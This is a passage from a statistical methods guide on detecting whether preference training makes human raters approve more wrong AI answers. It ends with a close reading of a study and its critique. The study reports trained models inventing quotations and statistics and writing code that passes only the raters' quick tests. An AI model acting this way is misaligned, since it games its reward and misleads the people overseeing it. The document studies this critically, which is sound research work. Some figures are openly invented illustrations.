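With d = 0.346, as in the example, and δ = 0.10, n is about 264. This ignores the correlation between judgments by the same rater. With an ICC of 0.05 and 28 pairs per rater, the design effect raises n to about 620.

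Ten raters can't provide the equivalent of 264 independent pairs, however many answers each one judges. *A multicomponent family support intervention in intensive care units*, the plan for a hospital trial, gives the rule: the minimum number of clusters is the unclustered sample size times the ICC. Here that is 264 × 0.05 = 13.2, so at least 14 raters. Numbers close to the minimum are very inefficient:

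| Raters | Pairs per rater | Total pairs | Questions to ask, if 28% are both-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Impossible | | |
| 15 | 140 | 2,100 | 7,500 |
| 20 | 37 | 740 | about 2,640 |
| 30 | 15 | 450 | about 1,610 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | about 1,430 |

The running example, with 280 pairs and 10 raters, could reliably detect only a rise of about 15 points.

Standard calculators need care because many assume two unrelated samples. Kotawala shows that multiplying the per-group output of some common ones by one minus the correlation gives about half the right number. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 questions instead of 1,028. (Kotawala describes Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired, but it does take the pairing into account.)

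### Oversampling and reweighting

When an answer key makes gold labels cheap, a study can grade a large pool of answers first and then choose which ones to show raters. Choosing more of the wrong ones gives a better estimate of the false-positive rate. To recover the overall approval rate, we then weight each group by its share of the pool, 65% correct and 35% wrong for the trained model. With 1,000 verdicts, the standard errors in points are:

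| Answers shown to raters | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 correct, 350 wrong | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 500 correct, 500 wrong | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 100 correct, 900 wrong | 3.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

An even mix barely raises the standard error of the approval rate. The extreme mix nearly doubles it, because each of the 100 correct answers stands for 6.5 answers in a sample of the natural mix, so a single unusual verdict counts 6.5 times. The false-positive rate needs no weights, since every wrong answer had the same chance of selection. It would need them if the study also oversampled hard questions.

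Raters who see mostly wrong answers may grow suspicious and reject more answers, and weights can't correct for that. Keeping the mix of right and wrong answers close to the natural one avoids the problem.

Researchers can direct experts' labelling time in the same way. Ren and colleagues gave their experts 107 solutions that an automatic check had flagged as shortcuts and 193 that it had not, because a random sample would have contained too few shortcuts. The experts classed 35.2% of the 300 as shortcuts, but because of how the sample was chosen, that figure isn't an estimate of how common shortcuts are overall.

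### A bootstrap for the rate split

The three parts of the rate split combine several rates, so their standard errors have no simple formula. The bootstrap estimates them by recalculating the split on many resampled versions of the data. If each rater judged a separate batch of questions, the steps are:

1. Draw 10 raters at random from the 10, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
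2. Keep each drawn rater's whole batch, with both answers to every question, their gold labels and the verdicts.
3. Recalculate the four-cell tables and the rate split.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results for each part.

When each rater judged a separate batch of questions, resampling raters also resamples their questions, so resampling questions again within each batch would count their variation twice. When every rater judged every answer, Pandita and colleagues' method resamples questions and raters separately and keeps the sampled raters' verdicts on the sampled questions.

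In the running example, the choice of questions alone would give margins of error of about 1.3 points for the 4.8-point change in accuracy and 2.5 points for the 8.5-point change in the false-positive rate. The margin for the 2.3-point change in the true-positive rate could be as large as 2.6 points, depending on how often raters approved both correct answers to the same question. Differences between raters would widen all three margins, and with only 10 raters, the bootstrap tends to underestimate how much.

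### A regression model of approval

A mixed logistic model handles questions and raters in one calculation. It predicts the log odds that a rater approves an answer:

log odds = β₀ + β₁ × correct + β₂ × trained + β₃ × correct × trained + rater effect + question effect

"Correct" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "trained" is 1 for the trained model. The rater effect allows for strict and lenient raters, and the question effect for questions whose answers tend to win approval. Without these two effects, the running example gives:

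| Term | Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (β₁) | Initial model's correct answers against its wrong ones | 6.0 |
| Trained (β₂) | Wrong answers after training against before | 2.25 |
| Interaction (β₃) | Correct-against-wrong ratio after training, divided by the ratio before | 0.58 |

The interaction measures the change in how well raters tell right from wrong. The odds of approval were 6 times as high for a correct answer as for a wrong one before training and 3.5 times as high afterwards, so the interaction is 3.5 / 6 = 0.58. Its 95% interval would be 0.39 to 0.88 if all verdicts were independent.

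The gap s − f can change even when the interaction is zero (an odds ratio of 1). For example, if the false-positive rate rose from 40% to 60% and the odds ratio between the true-positive and false-positive rates stayed at 6, the true-positive rate would rise from 80% to 90% and the gap would shrink from 40 points to 30. Calculating the split in points therefore requires both the model's predicted approval rates and the measured accuracies.

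Adding the question effect makes β₂ depend largely on comparisons between wrong answers to the same question, which removes much of the composition effect. The rater effect alone assumes that training changed every rater's verdicts equally, so the model also needs to let the effect of "trained", and preferably the interaction, vary by rater. Otherwise its intervals will be too narrow, for the same reason as in the unadjusted McNemar test.

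In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use models of this family to separate the sources of variation in benchmark results and estimate each question's difficulty. The UK's AI Security Institute proposes a Bayesian version for assessing AI models and their automated graders at the same time.

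These models can become unstable when the data contain few cases of an outcome. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested one interaction on 20 questions and got p = 0.025 from the standard calculation but 0.18 from a bootstrap, because some resamples contained hardly any cases of the rare outcome. The same problem could occur here if the model being evaluated gives few wrong answers.

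### Labelling only the approved answers

A study might save money by sending only approved answers to the experts. For the trained model, they would find 546 correct and 210 wrong. Those counts give the undetected-error share and the error share among approved answers. With the same labels for the initial model, they also give the count split. The false-positive rate remains unknown because the experts haven't checked the 244 answers that raters rejected. It could be anywhere from 46% (210/454), if all 244 were wrong, to 100%, if none were. Accuracy could be anywhere from 54.6% to 79.0%, so the rate split can't be calculated either.

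Medical researchers call this partial verification. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer screening, where usually only men with a high test result have a biopsy. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out the unverified cases overstates sensitivity and understates specificity. In the case above, leaving them out would put both the true-positive and false-positive rates at 100%, because raters had approved every labelled answer.

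Labelling a random sample of the rejected answers solves the problem. Suppose experts label 61 of the 244 and find 35 wrong. Each labelled answer has a sampling weight of 4, so about 140 of the rejected answers are wrong. Raters also approved 210 wrong answers, so the false-positive rate is about 210/350, or 60%. The uncertainty from labelling only a quarter of the rejected answers gives a range of about 56% to 65%. Medical studies often use a correction by Begg and Greenes based on the same idea. It requires that the chance of being labelled depend only on the rater's verdict, which fails if experts choose answers because they look suspicious. The correction is also unreliable when the sample contains very few wrong answers, such as 2 among the 61.

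## Testing why more wrong answers are approved

On the 280 questions that both models got wrong, raters approved 51.8% of the initial model's answers and 60.0% of the trained model's. A change in the mix of questions can't explain this rise. Raters may have become more lenient towards all of the model's answers, they may have become worse at telling right from wrong, or the errors may have become subtler. These explanations predict different changes in how often raters approve correct answers, so a study can start to separate them without collecting new data.

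### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory comes from experiments on perception, in which people try to detect something faint, such as a quiet tone in noise. For raters, the theory assumes that some answers make a more convincing impression than others. Correct answers are more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the rater approves any answer convincing enough to pass a threshold. Two figures then describe the rater:

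d′ = z(s) − z(f)

criterion = −½ [z(s) + z(f)]

The function z converts a percentage to a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the rater's average impressions of correct and wrong answers. A d′ of zero means the rater can't tell them apart. The criterion is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages, and it is negative when the rater is lenient.

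| | s | f | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model, all answers | 80.0% | 40.0% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Trained model, all answers | 84.0% | 60.0% | 0.74 | −0.62 |
| Initial model, matched questions | 80.0% | 51.8% | 0.80 | −0.44 |
| Trained model, matched questions | 85.1% | 60.0% | 0.79 | −0.65 |

In the matched rows, d′ hardly changes and the criterion falls by 0.20. These rows remove the composition effect by taking s from the both-right questions and f from the both-wrong ones. The figures for all answers include that effect, which makes raters appear to have become much worse at telling right from wrong.

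The next table shows what each explanation would predict if it alone had raised f from 51.8% to 60.0%:

| Explanation | s | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters more lenient towards all answers | 85.3% | 0.80 | −0.65 |
| Raters worse at telling right from wrong | 73.7% | 0.38 | −0.44 |
| Errors subtler, threshold unchanged | 80.0% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Observed on matched questions | 85.1% | 0.79 | −0.65 |

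The observed figures fit leniency almost exactly, but they are less certain than this close fit suggests. If all verdicts were independent, the margin of error for the change in d′ would be about 0.3, so d′ could have fallen by nearly as much as it did in the figures for all answers.

The criterion can also fall without anyone becoming more lenient, because it measures the threshold's position relative to a midpoint that moves when errors become subtler. Data from *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) show this. Each of 800 people read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement about an image and said whether the reasoning contained an error. Some explanations were sound, and others had a planted omission, contradiction or invented detail. People found no error in 84.5% of the sound explanations, 60.6% of those with an omission and 31.0% of those with a contradiction.

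If "no error" counts as approval, d′ is 0.75 for omissions and 1.51 for contradictions, and the criteria are −0.64 and −0.26. People didn't know in advance which kind of error to expect, so they can't have set a more lenient threshold for omissions, which were just harder to notice. A training run that replaced contradictions with omissions would therefore raise f and lower the criterion without changing s, so the rise in s is better evidence of leniency than the criterion is.

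### Checking the equal-variance assumption

Both formulas assume that impressions of correct answers vary as much as impressions of wrong ones. If they don't, a change of threshold alone can change d′. For example, if impressions of correct answers had 1.25 times the spread, lowering the threshold until f rose from 51.8% to 60.0% would reduce d′ from 0.80 to 0.76, although raters could tell right from wrong just as well as before.

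Graded confidence ratings can be used to test the assumption. Raters choose from, say, six levels ranging from "certainly wrong" to "certainly correct" instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Counting only the top level as approval, then the top two, and so on up to the top five, gives five pairs of s and f for the same rater. Plotting z(s) against z(f) should give a straight line. Its slope, b, is the spread for wrong answers divided by the spread for correct ones, so equal spreads give a slope of 1.

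Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, gives about 0.80 as typical for human recognition memory. When he applied the method to language models' confidence in their own answers, the slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions. With unequal spreads, a different measure of sensitivity replaces d′:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + b²)) × [z(s) − b·z(f)]

Cacioli's paper puts the slope beside z(s) instead, which is correct only if b is the inverse ratio. At a slope of 0.8, sensitivity on the matched questions would go from 0.89 to 0.93, so the conclusion would still hold.

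Ratings are less useful if raters' confidence has little to do with whether they are right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), programmers who judged statements about what a piece of code should guarantee were about equally confident whether their judgements were right or wrong.

### Rewriting answers in the other model's style

Signal detection analysis can't distinguish a lower threshold for approval from a change that makes all answers, right and wrong, more convincing by the same amount. If the same raters judged both models without knowing which was which, something in the answers must have changed their verdicts. It could be the presentation, such as a more confident tone, or the content.

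A style swap separates the two. An editor or a language model rewrites the initial model's wrong answers in the trained model's style, and the reverse, while keeping every claim the same. Different raters judge each version. Invented results for the 280 both-wrong questions might look like this:

| Wrong answers approved | Initial model's style | Trained model's style |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model's claims | 145 (51.8%) | 162 (57.9%) |
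| Trained model's claims | 151 (53.9%) | 168 (60.0%) |

The trained model's style adds 17 approvals whichever model made the claims, and its claims add 6 in either style. Style would therefore account for 6.1 of the 8.2 points and claims for 2.1. The study should also swap the style of correct answers. If the trained model's style raises approval of both correct and wrong answers, it makes raters more lenient. If it raises approval only of wrong answers, it makes errors harder to detect.

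Rewriting can introduce or remove mistakes, so someone needs to check the rewritten answers against the gold labels again. It can also affect approval just by making the answers more polished. To account for this, the editor should also rewrite each answer in the style of the model that wrote it and use those versions in the comparison.

Park and colleagues changed only the tone of their explanations, by swapping words such as "might" for "definitely". People reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. These rates appear to cover sound explanations as well as flawed ones, because they average about 46%, compared with 58% for flawed explanations alone. The drop of 10 points could therefore mean that people missed more errors, raised fewer false alarms, or both. Tone hardly affected people's stated agreement with the judgement or their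 trust in the system. The subject was moral reasoning, where correctness is harder to establish than in mathematics or programming.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a closer match to the style swap, using automated judges. They rewrote models' reasoning without changing the final answers, then had three language models judge whether each answer was correct. Their main measure averages the judges' accuracy on right and wrong answers, giving equal weight to those that are easy and hard to judge without the reasoning. On competition mathematics, putting the reasoning into numbered steps barely changed this average, but it made the judges stricter with answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Their approval rate fell by 3 to 9 percentage points for wrong answers and by 3 to 4 points for correct ones.

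Presentation can also affect sensitivity, because some of it indicates whether an answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, wrote explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and people's confidence in the answers followed the wording. When the researchers simulated matching the wording to the model's internal probability of being right, people could distinguish correct from wrong answers better than with the model's default explanations. So if preference training removes hedges that the initial model used mostly when it was wrong, raters would lose a clue and sensitivity would fall, even though no claim had changed.

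### Showing answers without explanations

A study can also show some raters the full answer and others only its conclusion. Suppose raters who see the full text approve more of the trained model's wrong answers than the other model's. If the difference disappears when raters see only the conclusions, the explanations are responsible. If raters still approve more of the trained model's wrong conclusions, the conclusions themselves have become more plausible. This test works for a number or a yes-or-no answer, but less well for a program, where the code is both the answer and the evidence for it.

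In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, varied whether an AI system's answer came with an explanation and with links to sources. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, and agreed with the system if they submitted the same answer. The last two columns follow from the published percentages:

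| What people saw | Agreed when it was correct | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Sensitivity (d′) starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a separate group had answered correctly, so people's own guesses favoured the wrong answers. Explanations mainly made people more lenient, and the small rise in d′ is within sampling error. Sources improved d′ by about 0.5 and left the criterion almost unchanged, even though people clicked on a source only about 28% of the time. People also agreed less often with the three wrong explanations, out of 12, that contradicted themselves.

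Length has a similar effect to adding an explanation. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, with statements of about nine words that gave only the answer and a level of certainty. The long explanations made the 179 participants more confident in the answers but no better at telling right from wrong. The chance that a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the short statements. Guessing would give 50%. Participants knew little about many of the subjects, so experts might get more from a long explanation.

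Zhu and colleagues come closest to applying this design to preference training. They followed two small open models through their training and sorted answers by whether the judges could assess them correctly without seeing the reasoning. For one of the models, Tülu 3.1, the judges' verdicts on grade-school mathematics, once they could see the reasoning, were:

| Stage of training | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | d′ | Criterion |
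|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to judge, before preference training | 95.5% | 12.8% | 2.83 | −0.28 |
| Easy to judge, after | 97.7% | 17.6% | 2.93 | −0.53 |
| Hard to judge, before preference training | 87.2% | 28.3% | 1.71 | −0.28 |
| Hard to judge, after | 88.9% | 39.8% | 1.48 | −0.48 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that preference training made errors harder to detect by making the reasoning behind them look more convincing. The table supports this for the hard answers, where sensitivity fell. But the judges also approved more correct answers, and sensitivity rose slightly on the easy answers, so much of the change looks like the judges becoming more lenient. Some of it may also have occurred because accuracy rose from 66% to 82% and the remaining errors were on different questions.

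The judges were language models, and there is little evidence from people. When 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems, they were correct 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with the reasoning as well. With about 150 judgements in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Giving raters more time

Giving raters more time tests whether they could find the errors if they looked harder. A study could randomly assign raters to spend, say, 3 or 10 minutes on each answer from both models. If the extra time removes the difference between the two models' false-positive rates, that would suggest raters can find the trained model's errors but usually don't take the time to look for them. If the difference remains, finding the errors may take knowledge that the raters lack.

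Observed checking times can't replace random assignment. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, participants took 123 seconds on average when they caught a wrong statement and 97 when they accepted one. But they often looked for a counterexample only after they had begun to suspect a mistake, so the extra time may have resulted from noticing the error rather than helped them notice it. An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), found almost no correlation between time and accuracy overall (0.10). Among people who saw an explanation, those who took longer tended to be less accurate (−0.54).

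If more time doesn't help, the next step is to give the same text to experts. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters, although its participants judged who had written a text, not whether it was correct. In its experiments, more than 3,800 people saw a human answer paired with an AI answer. When they had to pick the AI answer, their sensitivity (d′) was 1.36 for GPT-4's answers but only 0.77 for GPT-5's. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors identified the source 98.3% of the time for GPT-4 and still did so 92.5% of the time for GPT-5, so most of the clues were still in the text even though people made less use of them.

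The same could happen with errors. If experts who see only what the raters saw catch the trained model's mistakes as often as the initial model's, then the mistakes are no harder for a competent reader to detect, and the study's raters are missing clues in the material they were shown.

### How training changes style and correctness together

A style swap holds the claims fixed, but training can change them along with the style. Shapira and colleagues also worked out when raters' preferences lead to a higher reward for agreeing with a user's false belief than for correcting it. For a question that contains such a belief, they consider every pair of answers in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects them, and average the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. In the idealised case where the reward model can match the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers get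 a higher average reward if and only if this average is positive.

Winning most comparisons isn't enough. Suppose one agreeing answer competes with ten equally likely corrections. Raters prefer it to nine of them 60% of the time, but prefer it to the tenth, an excellent correction, only 1% of the time. The average log odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.1, so mild optimisation would reduce agreement. A few very good corrections in the preference data can therefore outweigh many slightly flattering answers. (Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring answers of each kind matter more than the averages.)

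The effect of optimisation also depends on the starting model. The same optimisation that raises the probability of an agreeing answer from 50% to 73% would raise a probability of 1% to only 2.7%. The analysis therefore predicts the largest increase in agreement on questions where the initial model was reasonably likely either to agree or to disagree.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour some of these answers because they share the user's misconception, but they haven't tested this. A study could ask raters for their own answer before showing them the model's. If the false-positive rate rose mainly for wrong answers that matched the rater's own, shared misconceptions would be a likely cause, because a general change in tone should affect the other wrong answers too. But asking first may make raters more careful, so a separate group should judge the answers without giving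 their own first.

Even training aimed only at style can change correctness. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the model's side of 1,617 real conversations in a warmer tone, keeping the content the same, and trained five models on the result. Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points across tests of factual and medical knowledge and resistance to falsehoods and conspiracy theories. When users stated a false belief, the increase was 11 points. When two of the five models were instead trained on a cold version of the same conversations, they did about as well as the originals or better, so further training in general was not the cause. Most of the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the problem could easily have gone unnoticed.

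The researchers used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training, and they measured the models' errors but not how many of them people would believe. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute accuracy to one part of training and persuasiveness to another. A 15-point gain in accuracy could be a 22-point gain from better answers minus a 7-point loss from learning a warmer style. The style swap would miss that loss because it only measures how style affects raters.

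### Why the verdicts can't show intent

None of these experiments can show that a model intends to mislead. Raters could give the same verdicts in every condition whether the model had learned to choose its words to deceive them or its training had merely favoured convincing errors. Shapira and colleagues' analysis, for example, explains growing agreement with false beliefs without assuming that the model has aims of its own.

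Showing that a model has information it doesn't pass on isn't enough either. Steyvers and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's internal probabilities ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 75% of the time, while people who read its explanations did so only 59% of the time. But the researchers had simply asked the model to explain its answer, and a habit of writing confident explanations would produce the same gap.

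## Working through a published study

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which Wen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, uses "mislead" for an effect that developers do not intend. Its evidence consists of gold labels and raters' verdicts. The paper reports how approval, rater error and the false-positive rate changed after preference training, and states that accuracy hardly rose. Those figures are enough to work out the count split.

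### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task was answering questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset whose passages average 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. Three to five people with no time limit had established the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues cut the original four options to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The second task was solving programming problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct if it passed every unit test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

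Both initial models were small. One was Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on 531 examples of answers with arguments, and the other was DeepSeek Coder 7B, fine-tuned on 2,148 problems with reference solutions. Further training with PPO, the reinforcement-learning method mentioned earlier, used three different rewards:

| Setting | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Task-specific question answering | A reward model that imitates people's verdicts on answers and arguments about such questions (8,525 examples) |
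| General question answering | A reward model fitted to 38,716 choices between two chatbot answers, made by users of the website Chatbot Arena |
| Programming | No reward model; a program earns the reward if it passes the two easiest unit tests |

The programming reward resembles the way raters check programs. In a pilot study, raters mostly ran a program on a few simple inputs, 2.4 on average. The two-test reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation between one rater and another (0.63) and higher than the correlation between the raters and the full set of tests (0.49). The training therefore rewarded programs for passing much the same checks that raters would later make, so some rise in undetected errors was to be expected, though its size was not known in advance.

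### Raters and verdicts

The question-answering raters were 35 native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, and the programming raters were 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. Wen and colleagues had started with 45 question-answering raters and 20 programming raters, but after a practice round they dropped those who were careless, cheated, or agreed with whatever the model argued. The remaining raters were probably harder to fool than the full group would have been.

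Raters had 3 minutes for each question-answering item, with the passage in front of them. Finishing the passage in that time would mean reading more than 1,200 words a minute, several times normal speed, so they had to search for the relevant part. Programming raters had 10 minutes and could run the program on their own inputs. Raters didn't know which model had produced an answer, and none saw the same question twice, so different people judged the two answers in each pair.

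Raters gave their confidence that the answer was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Ratings above 50% counted as approval, so 50% ("unsure") counted as rejection. The recovery formulas still work, because approval and rater error are both defined by this cutoff. But the false-positive rate can rise just because raters who had been unsure about a wrong answer moved up to 75%. In programming, the extra approvals of wrong programs were mainly ratings of 75%, so counting only 100% as approval would have shown a smaller rise.

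The payments in the programming task discouraged raters from answering "unsure". At full confidence, a correct verdict earned $9 and a wrong one earned $1. At 75% confidence, the amounts were $4 and $2. "Unsure" always earned $2. A rater who thought the odds were even would therefore make an average of $5 by choosing full confidence, $3 by choosing 75% and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues advise against treating the confidence levels as probabilities. The yes-or-no verdicts are safer to use, because a rater with any opinion had a reason to state it.

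### How they chose the questions

Each setting has 250 questions. On 200 of them, the two models were either both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers, so both were wrong on about 100. Only one model was right on each of the other 50. This mix differs from the natural one, so Wen and colleagues reweighted the verdicts to calculate accuracy, approval and rater error.

Their false-positive rate covers only the questions that both models answered incorrectly. In question answering, this rule does more than remove the composition effect. Each question has only one wrong option, so the two models must have chosen the same answer, and only their arguments can differ. A rise in approval therefore can't mean that the trained model picked a more plausible answer. This advantage doesn't apply to programming, because two wrong programs can contain different bugs.

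### The count split

The published results are:

| | Task-specific QA | General QA | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Rater error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate (both-wrong questions) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The recovery formulas work for changes as well as for levels:

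Δu = (ΔA + ΔE − Δc) / 2

change in approved correct answers = (ΔA − ΔE + Δc) / 2

Wen and colleagues write that correctness "barely increases". If we take the change in accuracy as zero, the formulas give the following results in points. These are calculations from the published figures and do not appear in the paper:

| | Task-specific QA | General QA | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected errors | +10.8 | +8.4 | +14.4 |
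| Approved correct answers | −4.8 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Approval | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |

On these figures, nearly all of the extra approvals went to wrong answers. In the task-specific setting, undetected errors rose more than approval did, because raters also approved fewer correct answers. Since accuracy contributes nothing here, the count split and the rate split agree, without the gap between 94% and 31% seen in the running example.

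The result doesn't depend on accuracy being exactly flat. Each point of accuracy gained moves half a point from undetected errors to approved correct answers. Undetected errors would have stayed level only if accuracy had risen by as much as approval and rater error combined (ΔA + ΔE), which is 21.6, 16.8 and 28.7 points in the three settings. For correct answers to make up even half of the approval gain, accuracy would have had to rise by as much as rater error did, or 15.6, 7.4 and 14.4 points. None of these rises would fit the description "barely". In the general setting, Chandna and colleagues put the original accuracy at about 52% before training and 50% after. With a 2-point fall, undetected errors would have risen by 9.4 points and approved correct answers by 0.0.

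We can also check the split against the published false-positive rates. If half of the question-answering choices are wrong, an increase of 10.8 points in undetected errors means the false-positive rate over all wrong answers rose by about 22 points, and an increase of 8.4 means it rose by about 17. For programming, Chandna and colleagues measured an accuracy of 35% for the initial model, so 65% of the programs are wrong and the rise is again about 22 points. The published rises on both-wrong questions are 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3. These are fairly close to our figures even though they cover different questions, so using only the both-wrong questions doesn't seem to distort the picture much.

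With half of the answers correct, the gap s − f equals 1 − 2E. In the task-specific setting, it fell from 14 points before training to −17 after, so raters approved wrong answers more often than correct ones and made more mistakes than random guessing would have. An error rate of 58.5% implies a negative gap whenever accuracy is between 41.5% and 58.5%. However, the error rate has a margin of at least 6 points, so the raters may have been close to guessing. In the general setting, the gap shrank from 18 points to 4.

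### How certain the changes are

With about 100 both-wrong questions, the changes in the false-positive rate have wide 95% confidence intervals:

| | Change, in points | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific QA | +24.1 | 11 to 38 |
| General QA | +23.5 | 10 to 37 |
| Programming | +18.3 | 5 to 32 |

These intervals ignore pairing, and also clustering by rater, which could matter a good deal in programming, with its 10 raters.

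The first two settings also give a rough idea of the noise. They appear to share an initial model, yet raters approved 41.0% of its wrong answers in one setting and 46.7% in the other. The questions that both the initial and trained models got wrong differ between settings because the trained models differ, and a gap of nearly 6 points is not unusual in samples of this size.

Wen and colleagues tested the rise in rater error by comparing each rater's error rate on the two models, which accounts for the clustering of judgments by rater. The error rate was higher on the trained model for 71% of raters in the task-specific setting (p = 0.003), 76% in the general setting (p = 0.003) and 90% in programming (p = 0.049). The programming result only just reaches significance.

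The raters made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs, but not because they tried less hard. In question answering, they used the full 3 minutes for both models. In programming, they spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the initial model's, and they wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's.

### What the wrong answers looked like

The raters' comments suggest why they approved more wrong answers. The initial model often undermined its own arguments, for instance by defending one option and then the other. The trained model argued more consistently. On a question about open-access journals, it supported a wrong answer with invented quotations, including an estimate that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the UK economy. The rater agreed and cited the statistics as the reason. The initial model had chosen the same wrong answer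 but offered only general reasoning.

The initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that a rater tried, while some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five tests that a rater tried. One of these fooled the rater even though it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The initial model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but did not fool the rater. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to check by reading. Raters therefore relied more on testing, and the model had learned in training to write programs that passed their tests.

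### The control trained on correct answers

Flat accuracy could mean that the reinforcement learning didn't work. To check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with the gold label as the reward, and had raters judge them on a random 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose without much gain in approval, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the other rewards.

In question answering, the model's explanations were part of the reason. The reward depended only on the chosen option, so nothing in the training improved the explanations, and many raters answered "unsure", which counts as a rejection. Someone watching only the approval rate would have preferred the models that had hardly improved. In programming, raters became more confident and better calibrated.

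The control shows that the training code could raise accuracy when the reward was accurate. It can't show whether the two question-answering reward models had any way of recognising a correct answer, because a program that compares the chosen option with the answer key doesn't need to read the passage. The main criticism of the study concerns this gap.

### The critique

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the study but found problems when they ran its code. In their critique, published on the ICLR blog track in 2026, they accept that optimising for human feedback can encourage a model to mislead people, but dispute that this experiment shows how much that happens in ordinary preference training.

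In question answering, the code cut each story to 482 tokens before showing it to the model being trained, which is about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question, and it judged that 86–88% did not. A model that answered all the remaining questions correctly and guessed on the others would reach an accuracy of only 56–57%. Flat accuracy is therefore what this setup would produce even with a perfect reward for truthfulness. (GPT-4o's judgements are only an estimate, though it answered over 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.)

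The reward models were given the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. They could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check its quotations, and the model would lose no reward for inventing a statistic about open access. The raters could check quotations against the story, and their comments show that they sometimes did.

The published initial model was also heavily biased toward one letter, answering "B" 88.5% of the time. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the resulting models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, which was "A" for some models and "B" for others. Most correct answers from models like these are lucky guesses, even though the models also give an argument for them.

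That habit also affects how precisely the change in undetected errors can be estimated from the 250 questions. With two options, the models are both right or both wrong exactly when they choose the same letter. If the original trained model had settled on "B", the two models would have agreed on about 87% of questions, and the reweighted sample would be as informative as about 240 equally weighted questions. If it had settled on "A", they would have agreed on only about 13%. The 50 questions on which they differed would then carry 87% of the weight, and the whole sample would be as informative as about 65 equally weighted questions. The margin of error for the change in undetected errors would be roughly 8 points in the first case and 15 in the second, compared with an estimated rise of 8.4 points in the general setting. The false-positive rates are unaffected because they are unweighted.

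The problems in the programming part of the study were milder. The study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. In the December 2025 version of their critique, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in programming.

### The rerun

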